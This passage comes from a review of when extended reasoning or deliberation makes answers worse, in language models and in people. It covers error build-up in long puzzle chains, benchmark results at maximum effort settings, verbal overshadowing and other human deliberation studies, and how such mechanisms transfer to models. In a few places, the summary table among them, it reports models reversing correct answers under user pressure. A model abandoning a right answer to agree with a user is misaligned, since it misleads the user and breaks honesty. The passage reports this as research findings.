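These results show one way that a false claim, like an invented fact, can get into a model's reasoning. All five models reasoned in every test, so the results can't show whether less reasoning would have helped them resist the claim.

### Errors that build up over many steps

A long chain can fail without any distraction. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each step has a chance $e$ of going wrong, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of success is

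$$P = (1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of success is 61% after 50 steps and falls below half after 69. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the model never repairs one, and that the answer depends on every step. Reasoning models do repair errors, and much of a long chain consists of checks that the answer may not depend on. The formula therefore suits tasks in which a model must keep exact track of something through a fixed series of changes.

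Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks including puzzles in which the model has to find the moves that turn one arrangement of items into another. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of moves that solves it. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50.

They argue that the error rate itself grows along the chain. To make each move, the model has to find the current arrangement in the text it has written, and they suggest that its attention becomes more diluted as that text gets longer. They write the error at step $d$ as

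$$e(d) = e_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L},$$

where $e_0$ is the starting error, $\gamma$ sets how fast attention decays, and $L$ is the number of steps over which the model can keep usable track of its own work. Their values for GPT-4o imply an error of about 2% at the start and a rise of 0.1 percentage points with every step. Adding up these errors over $m$ steps gives an upper limit on the chance of an error-free chain:

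$$P \le \exp\!\left(-m e_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L}\right).$$

The table compares this limit with a constant error of about 2.5% per step, chosen to match the result at depth 10.

| Depth | Constant error | Growing error | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| 30 | 47% | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 29% | 10% | under 10% beyond this depth |

GPT-4o's accuracy falls faster than it would with a constant error rate. The growing-error formula matches this curve closely, but that is expected because it was fitted to the curve. Attention is one possible cause of the faster fall. Another is that deeper puzzles may contain harder individual moves, which would raise the error rate wherever those moves fall in the chain.

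Guo and colleagues tested their attention-based explanation against the alternative that models prefer reasoning of the wrong length. Training a model on solutions of the best length raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and prompting for longer reasoning raised it by 0.8. They had expected gains of at least 5 and more than 10 points, respectively, if preference were the problem, but they acknowledge that they set those thresholds themselves. The small gains suggest that the models are limited by ability rather than preference, but they don't show that attention is what limits that ability. Guo and colleagues estimate that the spread of attention they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in error. They attribute the rest to weaker attention to the key tokens, which they did not measure separately.

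A more direct test would put the same move at step 5 and at step 40, in chains with no errors so far. If the difficulty of the moves explains the errors, the model should fail equally often at both steps. If attention explains them, the model should fail more often at step 40, and it should recover when given the same arrangement in a fresh prompt without the earlier text.

On either account, the drop from 78% to 34% is a difference between shallow and deep puzzles. It doesn't show that GPT-4o would have solved the deep puzzles with less reasoning, and the model may never have represented the correct answers to them. In practice, it is better to have a program carry out the exact steps. Across twelve models, those that could use tools solved 76% to 94% of the puzzles, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning alone.

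### The highest effort settings of 2026 models

Many commercial models have an effort setting that controls how much they write before and between actions. Claude's levels are low, medium, high, extra-high and maximum. Developers publish scores at several levels, so readers can check whether the highest setting scores best.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports one large drop in performance at maximum effort. It occurred on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Opus 4.8 ended with $5,787 at high effort and $2,992 at maximum. The card gives no confidence intervals for these balances, which result from thousands of linked decisions and could vary a lot between runs. The previous model, Opus 4.7, earned more at maximum effort, ending with $10,937 compared with $7,971 at high effort. On SWE-bench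 Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, Opus 4.8 did best at extra-high effort, and the card describes its result at maximum effort as comparable.

Anthropic's June 2026 card covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with and without certain safeguards. Fable 5 was tested on Vending-Bench 2 at every effort level and did best at high, with $5,680. The card's charts also show small declines on two other tests. On the main set of FrontierCode, another programming test, both the new model and Opus 4.8 scored lower at maximum effort than at extra-high. On DeepSearchQA, which requires long web searches, Mythos 5 did slightly worse at high effort than at medium, and the earlier Mythos Preview did slightly worse at maximum than at high.

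Chance could explain the declines on DeepSearchQA. Mythos 5 scored 94.2% (±1.3 points) at maximum effort. If its other scores have similar margins and the runs are independent, scores at two effort levels would have to differ by nearly two points to be distinguishable from noise.

Time and token limits are another possible cause. Each DeepSearchQA run was limited to a million tokens. At extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, runs timed out 2.7 times as often with one version of the testing software as with another. An agent that reasons more may reach a fixed limit before it finishes, even if all its reasoning is sound.

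Extra reasoning effort sometimes makes no difference because the model already scores near the maximum. Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad at medium, high and extra-high effort.

Opus 5, released after these models, improved up to the highest effort setting on two tests of professional work. According to Anthropic, its rating on GDPval-AA rose from 1,827 at extra-high effort to 1,861 at maximum, which means the maximum setting would win about 55% of direct comparisons between the two. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates long office projects, its rating rose from 1,606 at high effort to 1,693 at extra-high and 1,720 at maximum. For current models, losses at the highest setting look occasional and mostly small. The cards report only scores, so we can't tell from them whether any model had a right answer and lost it.

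The table below lists the evidence for each condition. "None" in the last column means nobody reported reading the model's internal states for that result.

| Condition | Size of the loss | Likely process | Hidden-state evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant numbers or code in a counting question | 10 to 20 points for Claude Opus 4 | The model works the distractors into its answer | None |
| Palindromes | 6.6 points for Qwen3.6-27B | Possibly slips in spelling out letters | None |
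| Logic questions (LogiQA2) | Recovery rate 13.4 points lower in reasoning models; not a loss of accuracy | Unclear, partly the way the study counts faults | Probes for reasoning behaviours in one model, none for the right answer |
| Nested beliefs (HiToM) | 14.5 points for o3 between lowest and highest effort | Long reasoning breaks down, or the response hits a token limit | None |
| User pressure, science questions | No comparison with less reasoning | An early sentence turns the model towards the user's answer | Probes read the model's current leaning, none test whether the right answer survives |
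| User pressure, image questions | 11% to 60% of right answers reversed; no comparison with less reasoning | The user's claim enters the reasoning | None |
| Puzzles with many moves | No comparison with less reasoning | Errors build up, perhaps faster as the chain grows | Attention patterns only |
| Highest effort settings | $2,795 on Vending-Bench 2 for Opus 4.8; small on other tests | Chance, time and token limits, or harmful reasoning | None |

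## When deliberation worsens human judgment

People, too, can do worse after putting their thoughts into words or deliberating for longer, but the quality of the evidence varies. Describing a face shortly before a lineup clearly makes people less likely to pick out the right person. Giving reasons for a preference, searching for hidden rules and explaining a pattern can also worsen judgment, but these effects either occur only under some conditions or have weaker evidence behind them. The claim that people make better complex decisions by leaving them to unconscious thought failed a large test. When people reconsider their answers, they usually gain more right answers than they lose.

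Psychologists in these experiments inferred what people knew from what they chose, said or recognised, so the studies have no equivalent of an answer that a probe reads from a model's internal activations. Most of the studies also compare two groups, only one of which had to describe, explain or deliberate, so they measure the net difference between the groups, not how many individuals went from a right answer to a wrong one.

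### Describing a face

In 1990, the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that describing a face can make it harder to recognise. Their participants watched a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes writing a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated task, such as listing US states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. In the first experiment, 64% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 39% of those who had described him. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing, and it was surprising because rehearsing something usually strengthens the memory of it.

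Their fourth experiment found a similar drop, from 71% to 49%, but the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from less than 1 to 44 percentage points. Later studies tended to find smaller effects. They also reported more statistically significant results than their sample sizes should have produced, a sign that failed experiments often went unpublished.

In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated both experiments in many laboratories to get a reliable estimate. Schooler supplied the original video and photographs and helped write the instructions. Each laboratory registered its plan in advance.

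The organisers meant to copy the first experiment, in which people spent 20 minutes on another task before they described the robber. By mistake, the instructions put the description straight after the video and a 20-minute crossword after the description, much as in the fourth experiment. One laboratory noticed the error, and 22 of the 31 then ran a second round in the intended order. The organisers decided on the second round before anyone had analysed the results of the first.

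| When people described the robber | Drop in the 1990 study | Laboratories in the replication | Right choices, control then description | Drop in the replication (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video | 22 points | 31 | 55%, 51% | 4.0 points (0.9–7.2) |
| 20 minutes later, just before the lineup | 25 points | 22 | 54%, 38% | 16.3 points (12.1–20.5) |

In the delayed order, describing the robber lowered accuracy in all 22 laboratories, by 11 to 29 points, which makes this one of the better-established effects in this area. In the immediate order, every laboratory's interval included zero, and in ten laboratories the people who wrote descriptions did better than the control group. The combined data for the immediate order show a small effect, which would have been missed by counting the laboratories that found one on their own.

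Changing the order alters two intervals at once. In the second round, people waited 20 minutes before describing the robber and then went straight to the lineup. If the effect depends on the wait before the description, it could weaken many real identifications, because witnesses seldom describe a suspect immediately after a crime. It would matter much less to the police if it depends on seeing the lineup immediately after giving a description, which witnesses seldom do.

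Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues varied the timing more finely in *Nonlinear effect amplification*. They tested 4,501 American adults online and randomly assigned them to write about either the robber or countries and capitals 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes after the video. The control groups picked the right man 28% to 30% of the time. Describing him made almost no difference at 5 or 10 minutes but lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points at 15 minutes and 6 at 20. The drop in the laboratories was 16 points, but the control groups there were also much more accurate. Relative to the control groups, people who described the robber lost a fifth to a quarter of the correct identifications online at the two longer delays, and about 30% in the laboratories.

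The researchers kept the total time before the lineup the same, so a longer wait before the description meant a shorter one after it, and the study can't fully separate the effects of the two intervals. It does suggest that the lineup need not follow the description immediately, because people in the 15-minute group solved puzzles for another five minutes before they saw the lineup.

Protzko and colleagues conclude that the effect appears suddenly, and they use a second study of 3,174 people to place the change between 12 and 14 minutes. Their first study is only weak evidence for a sudden change, because the effects at 10 and 15 minutes differed by about 6.5 points, with a margin of error of about 7. A gradual increase would also fit those results.

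### Weaker memory or greater caution

People who have just struggled to describe a face may realise how little they remember and become reluctant to choose anyone. They would then make fewer correct identifications even if the description had not harmed their memory. In the 1990 experiments and the replication, the robber was always among the photographs, so "not present" was always wrong.

Caution clearly contributes to the effect. In both rounds of the replication, among people who made an error, those who had described the robber were more likely than the control group to have answered "not present" rather than picked a wrong face. Online, 39% of those who wrote a description after 20 minutes said that the robber wasn't there, compared with 23% of the control group. Among people who chose a face, 39% in each group chose correctly.

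Some damage to memory may not show up in that last comparison. If extra caution mainly stops people with weak memories from choosing, those who still choose a face should be more accurate than the control group, but they weren't. After 15 minutes, even among people who chose a face, those who had described the robber were less accurate than the control group (32% against 39%).

A better test includes lineups without the culprit, so that researchers can measure false identifications as well as correct ones. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, ran four such experiments with a total of nearly 3,900 people. Two used a lineup of six photographs, and two a single photograph, known as a showup. The table gives the share of people who identified the robber when he was there, and the estimated share who identified an innocent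 suspect when he wasn't.

| Test and time of description | Correct identifications, control then description | False identifications, control then description | Ability to tell guilty from innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineup, at once | 49%, 52% | 11%, 9% | No clear difference |
| Lineup, after 20 minutes | 62%, 38% | 9%, 7% | Worse after describing |
| Single photograph, at once | 65%, 57% | 29%, 18% | No clear difference |
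| Single photograph, after 20 minutes | 68%, 43% | 25%, 17% | Worse after describing |

False identifications fell in all four experiments, as expected if describing a face makes people more cautious. But caution can't explain the whole effect after a delay, because delayed descriptions also made people worse at telling a guilty person from an innocent one. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve, which is also used for probes, calculated from people's confidence ratings for single photographs. It fell from 0.77 to 0.70 when people described the robber after 20 minutes.

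The practical damage may still be limited. In the delayed lineup experiment, highly confident identifications were correct 91% of the time among people who had written a description and 95% among those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Witnesses who have described the culprit may be less likely to identify anyone, but their very confident identifications remain fairly reliable.

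### How words could interfere with a memory

*Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) compares this caution with two other explanations. The first is that words capture a face badly, and people may later rely on their inaccurate description instead of what they saw. On this account, the harm should be greatest when people perceive more than they can express.

A study of wine tasting fits that prediction. Describing a wine made untrained wine drinkers worse at recognising it. It made no difference to trained tasters, who had words for what they tasted, or to people who didn't drink wine and presumably noticed less. These groups could have differed in other ways, so the same researchers later ran a study in which they trained the participants, this time on mushrooms. Describing a mushroom tended to hurt recognition in people who had learned to tell mushrooms apart by sight, but it helped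 those who had learned concepts for describing them.

The content of the descriptions may also explain why timing matters. Wilson and colleagues found that descriptions written straight after the video contained more words that distinguished the robber from the other men. They then gave the descriptions to people who hadn't seen the video. Of those who read an immediate description, 14% (about nine people) picked the robber out of eight photographs, compared with 3% (about two people) of those who read a delayed one. Guessing would give 12.5%, so the immediate descriptions hardly helped readers, and the delayed ones may have pointed them towards the wrong men.

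Other findings are hard to explain by the content of the descriptions. Describing one face also made people worse at recognising a second face they hadn't described. In another study, describing a car impaired memory for a face. Many studies found that people who wrote better descriptions were no better at picking out the right face.

The second explanation is that describing a face changes how people look at the faces they see next. People normally recognise a face as a whole but describe it feature by feature, and they may still be looking for separate features when they reach the lineup. One experiment produced a similar effect without any description, using large letters made up of small ones. People who had to name the small letters were then worse than a control group at picking out the robber, and people who had to name the large letters were better. This explanation also accounts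 for why describing one face can make people worse at recognising other faces that nobody described. However, Chin and Schooler point out that researchers had hardly tried to measure the supposed shift directly, for instance by testing whether people pay more attention to small letters after describing a face.

Different mechanisms probably operate in different situations. *When do words hurt?* reports that the demands of the final memory test can change how much a description harms memory, or even reverse the effect. Most of this research used small samples, so the evidence that describing something after a delay harms memory is much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation.

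Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino argue in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing* that the original visual memory survives alongside the verbal version and competes with it. They cite the sixth experiment of the 1990 study, in which describing a face harmed recognition less when people had little time to respond. That study's researchers had predicted this because they thought the accurate visual memory came to mind before the description. In later work, listening to music or solving a maze before the test also reduced the harm.

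People who had described a face recognised it better with a shorter time limit or after a few minutes of music, which shouldn't have helped if the description had erased their memory of the face. Verbal overshadowing therefore seems more likely to leave the memory unused than to overwrite it. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiments compare groups and don't show any one person failing to recognise a face and then succeeding.

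### Giving reasons for a preference

For *Thinking too much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others, the control group, wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. All of them then rated the jams. The control group's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with those of expert tasters who had judged the jams for a consumer magazine. The correlation was 0.11 for the students who had written their reasons for liking or disliking the jams.

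In a second study, 243 students chose university courses. Some analysed the reasons for their preferences and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than a control group did.

Wilson and Schooler suggest a different mechanism for each kind of thinking. Analysing reasons draws people's attention to whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and they give it too much weight even if it had little to do with their original preference. Evaluating many attributes shows people that almost every option has good and bad points, so the options seem more alike and the good ones are harder to tell from the bad.

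The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, who doubt that unconscious thinking guides decisions, raise several objections in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, perhaps because they thought the researchers would check for consistency. Most students also tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have mixed up or forgotten the tastes. In an early version of the experiment, students who gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed more with the experts, but there were only five of these students.

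Another weakness is that the study used so few jams. Even with many more students, the result could depend on one or two jams with a feature that is easy to describe but a poor guide to quality. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the course study found the same pattern with quite different options.

Disagreeing with experts is also not clearly a mistake, since people can reasonably like a jam that experts don't. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude after reflection is not harmful in itself and could be an improvement, so they tested whether people were happy with their choices. Participants chose a poster to take home, some after thinking about their reasons. Those who thought about their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster from the others, and they were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later.

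These results make it plausible that giving reasons can worsen choices that depend on taste. But they don't seem to have been replicated on anything like the scale of the robbery experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The jam study also can't show that giving reasons worsens decisions in general. Newell and Shanks observe that its original conclusion was only that an unexamined choice is sometimes worth making.

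### Searching for rules and explaining patterns

People can learn things they find very hard to state. In experiments on artificial grammars, they study strings of letters that follow hidden rules. A grammar much simpler than the ones in these experiments might start every string with T, allow any number of Ps after it and end with S or X, so that TPPS is correct and TSP is not. After studying examples, people can often tell new correct strings from incorrect ones, although they can't explain how.

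In 1976, the psychologist Arthur Reber reported that people learned less when he told them to look for the rules behind a set of letter strings than when they simply memorised the strings. They probably came up with wrong rules and then applied them. Later results were mixed. Reber and colleagues found in 1980 that looking for rules could help if the strings were arranged so that their structure was easy to see, and other researchers found no difference between the two instructions. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) review this research in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* before testing language models on similar tasks, and they also note that only some studies find harm. The effect seems to depend on whether people have a realistic chance of finding the rules.

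Putting knowledge into words may also interfere with using it after the learning is over. Fallshore and Schooler (1993), in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks*, found that people who described what they had learned became worse at transferring it. This resembles verbal overshadowing, since people already had the knowledge when they tried to describe it. In Reber's experiment, the search for rules may instead have prevented people from acquiring the knowledge at all.

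Explaining can also impair learning when a pattern has exceptions. Asking people to explain what they observe usually helps them discover broad, simple patterns. But if most vehicles in one category are built for cold climates and most in another for warm ones, a learner also has to remember the few that break the rule. Joseph Jay Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder studied learning with such exceptions in two experiments published in 2013, one about objects and one about people. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, people who had to explain each case learned more slowly and made more errors.

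Williams and colleagues conclude that explaining makes people look for a rule that covers everything, so they keep a tempting rule too long. Two experiments from one team are limited evidence, but the mechanism is convincing because it also accounts for why explaining usually helps. The participants were still learning the categories, so their errors don't show that they lost answers they already had.

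Explaining a contradiction can also make it harder to notice. Suppose someone hears that everyone who drinks a certain potion falls asleep, and that Ann drank it and stayed awake. The two statements can't both be true. But if they have to explain how both could be true, they might suggest that Ann took an antidote, and then no longer notice the conflict. A 2012 study by Sangeet Khemlani and Philip Johnson-Laird found that people who had explained inconsistent statements became less likely to recognise the inconsistency.

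In other tasks, people do better by imagining an action than by reasoning in words. Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black studied one of these in 1999. Two glasses of the same height, one wide and one narrow, contain water up to the same level. Which has to tilt further before the water reaches the rim? Many people say that the angle is the same. When they hold an empty glass, close their eyes and tilt it as if it contained water, they correctly tilt the narrow one further. The correct angle $\theta$ satisfies

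$$\tan\theta = \frac{d}{r},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the water to the rim and $r$ is the radius of the glass, as long as the tilt doesn't expose the bottom. If the water is 3 cm below the rim, a glass with a radius of 3 cm has to tilt 45° and one with a radius of 2 cm about 56°. People who give the wrong answer in words evidently have some knowledge of the right one, but they can use it only through imagined movement.

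### Leaving the decision to unconscious thought

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis argued that conscious thought can handle only a few pieces of information at a time, while unconscious thought has much more capacity and weighs information better. On this view, people facing a complex choice should do best if they take in the facts and then think about something else.

In the usual experiment, participants read about three or four imaginary cars, each with ten or more attributes such as mileage and boot space. The attributes appear one at a time in random order. Some participants then choose at once, some think for a few minutes first, and others are distracted with anagrams before choosing. In a 2006 study in *Science*, Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that 60% of distracted participants chose the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated. Picking at random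 would also give 25%, so deliberation seemed to have left people with no useful information.

The design puts deliberation at a disadvantage because people can't look at the facts again while they think. Newell and Shanks also question how the researchers decided which car was best. Experiments of this kind often count every attribute equally, so cup holders matter as much as fuel economy. Later studies, including one of their own, asked people how much they cared about each attribute. Most people chose the car that suited their own priorities, whether they had deliberated, done something else or chosen at once.

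Many researchers failed to reproduce the original effect. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues published a much larger test, with 399 participants, whose conditions were chosen to favor unconscious thought. For example, they varied the difficulty of the distracting task because supporters had suggested that only a moderately demanding distraction would work. On average, about 60% of participants chose the best option, and distraction gave no advantage over deliberation.

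In the same paper's meta-analysis of earlier studies, the reported advantage came from studies with small samples. With 20 people in each group, two groups must differ by about 30 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, the small studies in print will show large effects even when the true difference is zero. The claim that distraction improves complex choices has failed its best test, and the experiments no longer give good reason to think that deliberating makes such choices worse.

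### First answers and second thoughts

To see individual answers change, researchers need two answers to the same question from the same person. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys collected these in 2017 with a two-response method. Their questions had a tempting wrong answer, and some asked whether a conclusion follows from two statements. For example, "Roses are flowers" doesn't follow from "All flowers need water" and "Roses need water", but it seems to because it is true.

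Participants first had to answer within a few seconds. In some experiments, they also had to remember a pattern of dots, which left them little attention for reasoning. They then saw the question again and could think for as long as they liked before giving a final answer. Each pair of answers shows whether a person was right both times, was wrong both times, corrected an error, or abandoned a right answer. The first answer serves much the same purpose as a forced answer from a language model.

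Bago and De Neys found that people often gave the right answer immediately, contrary to a common theory that people start with the tempting wrong answer and need deliberation to correct it. Most answers stayed the same after deliberation, and people who ended up right had usually been right from the start. Changes in either direction were much less common, so deliberation did not correct most errors or regularly replace right answers with wrong ones.

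Some of the early right answers could have been guesses, but guessing probably doesn't explain all of them, because people gave many of them quickly and with high confidence. People may also be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, in which case the method would underestimate how often deliberation changes their minds, for better or worse.

Other evidence shows deliberation helping with this kind of question. Liu and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Eoin Travers and colleagues in which people who took longer were more likely to reject a tempting wrong answer. The study also tracked people's mouse movements. Those who chose the right answer often moved the cursor towards the tempting one first, which suggests that they had to correct themselves. The two studies differ on how often people's first answer is right, but neither suggests that thinking longer usually makes answers worse.

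On real exams, students who changed their answers helped their scores more often than they hurt them, although many students believe they should stick with their first answer. In a 2005 study, Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller examined eraser marks on 1,561 multiple-choice psychology exams and found 3,291 changed answers. Of these, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another. Per exam, students gained about one right answer by changing and lost about half of one.

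Students changed only the answers they doubted, so the figures don't mean that they would have benefited from changing more. Some erasures may also have corrected marking mistakes. Still, changes were twice as likely to help as to hurt. Kruger and colleagues attribute the popular belief to memory. Changing a right answer to a wrong one causes more regret than failing to correct a wrong one, so students remember harmful changes better and overestimate how often they happen.

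Speaking one's thoughts aloud seems mostly harmless. In a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 comparisons with nearly 3,500 participants, Mark Fox, K. Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best separated thinking aloud, in which people say whatever passes through their minds, from having to describe or explain what they are doing. Thinking aloud had an average effect of $r = -0.03$, which is indistinguishable from zero. If half of all people succeed overall, this correlation means success rates of about 48.5% with thinking aloud and 51.5% without. Having to explain raised performance on average, probably because it made people think about things they would otherwise have ignored. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

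The meta-analysis is compatible with the research on faces because it covers people who spoke while they worked on a task, whereas the witnesses described the robber afterwards, from memory. It also fits the work on exceptions, because a habit that helps on most tasks can still do harm on a few.

The result is harder to reconcile with a 1993 study by Schooler and colleagues, in which speaking aloud hurt performance on insight problems, where the solution tends to come suddenly, but not on analytic ones. In another study that Chin and Schooler describe, thinking aloud hurt East Asian Americans' performance on reasoning problems but not European Americans'. An average close to zero could hide differences like these, but evidence from individual studies is weaker than the overall result.

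## Which human mechanisms carry over to language models

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu and colleagues gave language models six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words. They expected reasoning to lower a model's accuracy on a task if deliberation makes people worse at it and the limitation responsible also applies to models. Both people and models reason in language, for instance, so a weakness of language could affect both. Other human mechanisms may not carry over. A model can reread a long prompt, so it may not share people's memory limits, and it has no physical experience of tilting a glass for verbal reasoning to interfere with.

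### Six human tasks

For the grammar task, Liu and colleagues generated 100 sets of hidden rules for building strings of letters. The model was given 15 strings that followed one set of rules and had to say whether a new string followed them too. Half the new strings followed the rules and the others had one wrong letter, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4o was right on 87.5% of 4,400 strings when it answered immediately and on 64.4% when it reasoned first. Six of the other seven models tested both ways also lost accuracy, although three lost only about 2 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well with and without reasoning.

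The largest drop on this task, 36.3 points, is from GPT-4o without reasoning to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 440 of the strings. But GPT-4o's own accuracy fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it reasoned on a subset of the same size, so the change of model explains little of the gap.

In one failure, GPT-4o wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, although nine of the fifteen were shorter. It then rejected the correct string, DGBDQC, for having six letters. Every pair of neighbouring letters in that string also occurs in the examples, so checking pairs would have given the right answer. Telling GPT-4o to look for such pairs raised its accuracy with reasoning to only 68.4%.

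Three models took all six tests. The table shows their results without reasoning, then with it.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | 87.5%, 64.4% | 65.9%, 67.7% | 70.7%, 62.7% |
| Faces | 64.0%, 51.2% | 97.8%, 94.8% | 44.0%, 29.6% |
| Labels with exceptions (passes needed) | 2.9, 12.5 | 2.3, 6.4 | 2.4, 5.5 |
| Contradictions (one of three sets) | 53.2%, 93.9% | 65.2%, 67.5% | 62.7%, 58.8% |
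| Tilting glasses | 38%, 40% | 42%, 38% | 42%, 38% |
| Apartments (easiest choices) | 80%, 87% | 81%, 95% | 72%, 84% |

In the face task, the model saw a face and had to find the same person among five other pictures. All the faces in a problem fitted the same description of seven features, such as eye colour and hair length. All six models tested scored lower with reasoning, though for one the difference could be due to chance.

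To test how reasoning affects learning a rule with exceptions, the researchers showed the model ten vehicles one at a time, asked it to classify each, and told it whether it was right. An obvious feature, such as driving on glaciers, pointed to the right class for about eight of the ten. Only the licence plate identified every vehicle. The model repeated the list until it got all ten right in one pass or had completed 15 passes. With reasoning, GPT-4o needed 331% more passes, and its score levelled off at about eight out of ten, which is what a model would get by following the rule and ignoring the exceptions.

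Results on the other three tasks were mixed. When models judged whether two statements could both be true, reasoning helped GPT-4o a great deal but lowered the accuracy of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on most of the statements. Reasoning made no statistically significant difference on the glasses task, but with only 100 questions, the test could have missed a moderate effect. In the apartment task, models read 80 statements about each of four apartments and chose the best one. Reasoning mostly helped, except that Llama 3.1 70B often failed to give an answer.

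The apartment task is a poor test of whether a human mechanism carries over, because the largest study in people did not support the claim that deliberation harms such choices. Liu and colleagues also compared their 50 changes in performance with 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons, and no sample had a larger average drop. This comparison overstates how well the human research predicts failures in models, because the 50 changes come from only six tasks, and results from several models on the same task are not independent.

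All these results are for models from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the grammar task on newer ones. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports that extended thinking helped newer models on questions about social intent but hurt them on some about everyday physics.

### Implicit bias

One explanation for the grammar results is that reasoning disrupts whatever a model has picked up from statistical patterns. If so, it should also weaken the associations between words that models learn from ordinary text. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with stereotypes. In one test, a model had to attach either a man's or a woman's name to each word in a list about careers and families. Its bias score is

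$$\text{bias} = p_{\text{career}} + p_{\text{family}} - 1,$$

where $p_{\text{career}}$ is the share of career words that got the man's name and $p_{\text{family}}$ the share of family words that got the woman's. A fully stereotyped response scores 1 and a balanced one scores 0. The table shows averages over 15 stereotypes, with 50 runs of each.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
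| GPT-4.1, then o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning cut Claude's average score by about 69%, and the largest reduction in any setting was 91%. Gemini and Llama barely changed.

Apsel and Jones then tested words with no social meaning. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral, but "cause" tends to appear near negative words and "restore" near positive ones. The models had picked up these associations too, and reasoning did not significantly reduce them in any model. This counts against the idea that reasoning weakens statistical associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest instead that reasoning brings out values that developers trained into the models, such as avoiding stereotypes.

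Apsel and Jones used only one set of eight neutral words, and the contrast would be more convincing with a larger number. Reasoning also had no significant effect on five of the 15 stereotypes. Still, the result suggests that the grammar losses need a narrower explanation, such as the false rules that models write.

### Similar failures with different causes

People and models could fail the same task for unrelated reasons. A model may run out of tokens or give its answer in the wrong format, as Llama probably did on the apartment task. Liu and colleagues don't claim that models work the way people do, and they accept that their changes to the tasks may explain some of the mixed results.

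The evidence for a shared cause would be better if the same change to the task made the effect stronger or weaker in both people and models. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) took a step in this direction by giving both the same word analogies, and found that words with similar meanings interfered with performance in both. Such matches don't prove a shared cause, but each one makes coincidence less likely.

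Describing a face might alter a person's memory of it. That mechanism can't carry over to language models, because writing a chain of thought doesn't change a model's weights or its prompt. In the usual kind of language model, later tokens also can't change the hidden states of earlier ones, so whatever the model computed about the question before it began reasoning is still there. Reasoning can interfere only by changing what the model uses from its context when it computes the next token.

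### Words that fit the material badly

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares language to a compressed file that leaves out detail. For this loss of detail to harm a model as it may harm witnesses, the model's hidden states must contain visual detail that its text can't express, and its answers must depend on the text instead of that detail.

An easier version of the face task gives evidence against the human mechanism carrying over, although the original face results seem to fit it. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 problems in which the faces had different descriptions, so words could help tell them apart. If the mechanism carried over, reasoning should have done less harm than in the original task, but accuracy fell from 61% to 32%, more than twice the original drop.

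Models can also fail to describe things for which good words exist. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers taught two models made-up names for simple visual properties like colours and shapes. The models could draw the properties correctly in new combinations but could rarely say what the names meant. Janus-Pro, one of the two models, described shapes best, but scored only about 23%. The experiment tested description rather than reasoning, but the result suggests that a model's verbal account can be wrong even when its vocabulary is adequate.

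After a model misdescribes a part or texture in a picture, its later reasoning tends to build on the mistake instead of returning to the picture. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) proposes this to explain why long reasoning hurts when models have to tell very similar categories apart. The harm isn't inevitable, because a model trained with one kind of reinforcement learning scored almost the same whether the prompt asked for reasoning (75.6) or only an answer (75.8).

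This mechanism therefore carries over in a changed form. The difficulty for people may be that a face has more detail than words can capture, but the evidence suggests that the problem for models is more likely to be wrong descriptions.

### A simple rule that crowds out exceptions

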